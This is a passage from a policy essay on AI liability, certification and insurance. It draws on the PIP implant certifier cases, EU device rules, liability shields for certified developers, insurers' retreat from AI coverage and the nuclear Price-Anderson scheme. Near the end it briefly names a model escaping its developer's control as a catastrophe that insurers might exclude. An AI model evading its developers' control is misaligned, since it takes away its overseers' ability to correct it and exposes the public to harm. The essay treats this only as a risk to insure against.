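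French courts disagreed about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was at fault. In November 2013 a court in Toulon found that it had neglected its duties and ordered it to pay an initial €3,000 each to more than 1,600 women. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Parts of the litigation continued afterwards.

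In Germany, the patient Elisabeth Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps. Schmitt lost her case that June. But in 2020 Germany's highest civil court ruled in another PIP case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

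The courts' rule leaves a gap when a manufacturer hides the evidence well, because a certifier that finds nothing suspicious has no duty to look harder. The EU narrowed this gap in its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities and the European Commission also jointly assess the notified bodies.

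The stricter rules reduced the number of notified bodies for medical devices from about 80 to about 50 and made manufacturers wait longer for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to avoid shortages. But the EU did not give certifiers immunity. It requires them to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes their liability, and dozens still certify devices. At €3,000 each, compensating all 300,000 women would cost €900 million, which is close to FRONTIER's $1 billion threshold for a property catastrophe. Much larger disasters could still bankrupt any certifier.

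The AI equivalent of checking the silicone invoices would be comparing a developer's computing bills with the tests it says it ran. The July text gives an IVO "timely access upon request" to records, staff and systems. It does not expressly provide for unannounced visits, but the Under Secretary could add them to the minimum requirements for assessments.

### Certificates as a defence in court

According to the law firm Pillsbury, early versions of SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence in suits over personal injury or property damage, unless the developer caused the harm through intentional misconduct. A victim could then lose even after proving that the developer had been careless. LawAI notes that Connecticut's pilot does not fully shield developers from liability.

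Suppose a developer has a 3 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm for which a court would hold it liable. A safeguard that costs $12 million a year would cut that chance to 1 percent. The table shows what the safeguard would save a certified developer under three rules. The partial benefit, invented for this example, reduces expected damages by a quarter.

| Effect of the certificate | Expected damages without the safeguard | Expected damages with it | Saving from the safeguard |
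|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Partial benefit | $22.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| Complete shield | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With no legal benefit or a partial one, the developer would buy the safeguard to save money. With a complete shield, it would buy the safeguard only if its certifier insisted, so a lenient certifier would save the developer $12 million a year. The shield makes any certificate more valuable, including a false one, and removes the developer's financial reason to be safer than the certifier requires. A larger partial benefit could also remove that reason. If the certificate halved expected damages, the safeguard would save only $10 million, less than it costs, and the developer would skip it.

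Supporters see the shield as a fair exchange for higher standards. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Freedman said that a certified developer would meet a heightened standard of care, leaving "less risk than the industry standard". A voluntary scheme also needs some benefit to attract developers. After SB 813 stalled in 2025, Fathom nevertheless planned to change the type of legal protection.

American medical-device law ties legal protection to the depth of the review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval blocked most state injury claims over a heart catheter. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each such application. In 1996 the Court had refused similar protection for a pacemaker reviewed under a quicker procedure that took about 20 hours on average. By this reasoning, giving AI developers legal protection would be premature while certifiers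 still rely heavily on information they cannot verify.

Some recent proposals would preserve or increase developers' liability. OpenAI's June framework supports liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, but Khan points out that it states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

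### Making insurers judge the risk

Under the mandatory liability insurance that LawAI proposes, an insurer would have to assess a developer before deciding whether to cover it and at what price. If the insurer misjudged the risk, it would pay claims from its own capital, whereas an IVO with immunity would not.

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. In 1896, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model safety codes. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

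A developer with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss has an expected loss of $1 million a year. An insurer could charge a few million dollars a year to cover the expected loss, its expenses and the capital it sets aside. It would also have a reason to demand better safeguards, or to charge less once the developer had them.

A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, but no insurer could pay the claim. The entire American property and casualty insurance industry holds a little over $1 trillion in surplus capital, which it also needs to cover hurricanes, car crashes and other losses. An insurer with $20 billion in capital can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, a fiftieth of the full expected loss. It would base the premium on the smaller figure, and the developer would have far too little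 reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

A policy limit makes this problem worse. If the policy pays at most $300 million, a 0.1 percent annual chance of a claim costs the insurer an average of $300,000 a year. The insurer would not spend $20 million a year assessing the developer to avoid that loss.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Most of these exclusions concern ordinary businesses that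 use AI, and insurers that have permission to exclude a risk may not have done so.

Coverage for developers is also small. OpenAI can reportedly obtain only about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies, mostly for businesses that use the technology, cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

CSIS blames this partly on insurers' inability to see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Another problem is that many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year. If all the claims would instead come at once from one faulty model update, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10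 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the second case.

A law that required more coverage than insurers would sell would in effect ban frontier development. Congress would have to require no more coverage than the market could supply, or add government support.

CSIS also recommends that governments license IVOs, because insurers need somebody to verify what developers tell them. That need is a reason not to treat insurance as a replacement for certification. An insurer without its own AI experts would probably hire from the same small group of assessors that developers would otherwise use. But the insurer would have more reason than a developer to want a strict report, at least for losses up to its policy limit.

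### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the insurance that was available, added a government guarantee and capped total liability at $560 million per accident.

The present system has two layers of private money. Operators carry $500 million of insurance on each large reactor. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the layers provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to help the victims. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ten times that amount, so under the cap, victims or taxpayers could have to cover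 most of the cost of an accident that large.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar layered system for catastrophic AI losses. If five developers each agreed to contribute up to $3 billion after an accident, they would provide up to $15 billion. But $3 billion is nearly two years' revenue for a company that barely qualifies for FRONTIER's top tier, so the contributions would have to vary with company size.

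Shared liability also gives companies a reason to watch one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for some insurance. AI developers might be less willing to accept inspection by their peers because they compete directly and keep their methods secret, whereas most nuclear operators at the time had regional monopolies.

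### Insurers also compete for clients

A developer can shop for an insurer much as it can shop for a certifier. An insurer that asks few questions and charges half the proper price will win business. If the risk of a claim is 0.1 percent a year, that insurer has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one, and by then the people who sold the policies may have collected their bonuses and left.

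Before the 2008 financial crisis, a unit of AIG collected fees for guaranteeing mortgage securities against default, wrongly assuming it would almost never have to pay. When the securities collapsed, the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the company. AIG was not careful enough even though its own money was at risk.

State regulators could require AI insurers to hold more capital, but they would need their own estimate of the risk to know how much. Congress would also have to specify what the policies must cover, or insurers could compete by excluding the most likely disasters, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

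Insurers would also care only about harm for which a court would make the developer pay. If a terrorist used a model's advice to start an epidemic, victims might never be able to prove the connection, so the insurer would have little reason to worry about that risk. Under a complete tort shield, insurers would have no reason to check whether developers were safe with respect to any of the risks it covered, because developers could not lose in court.
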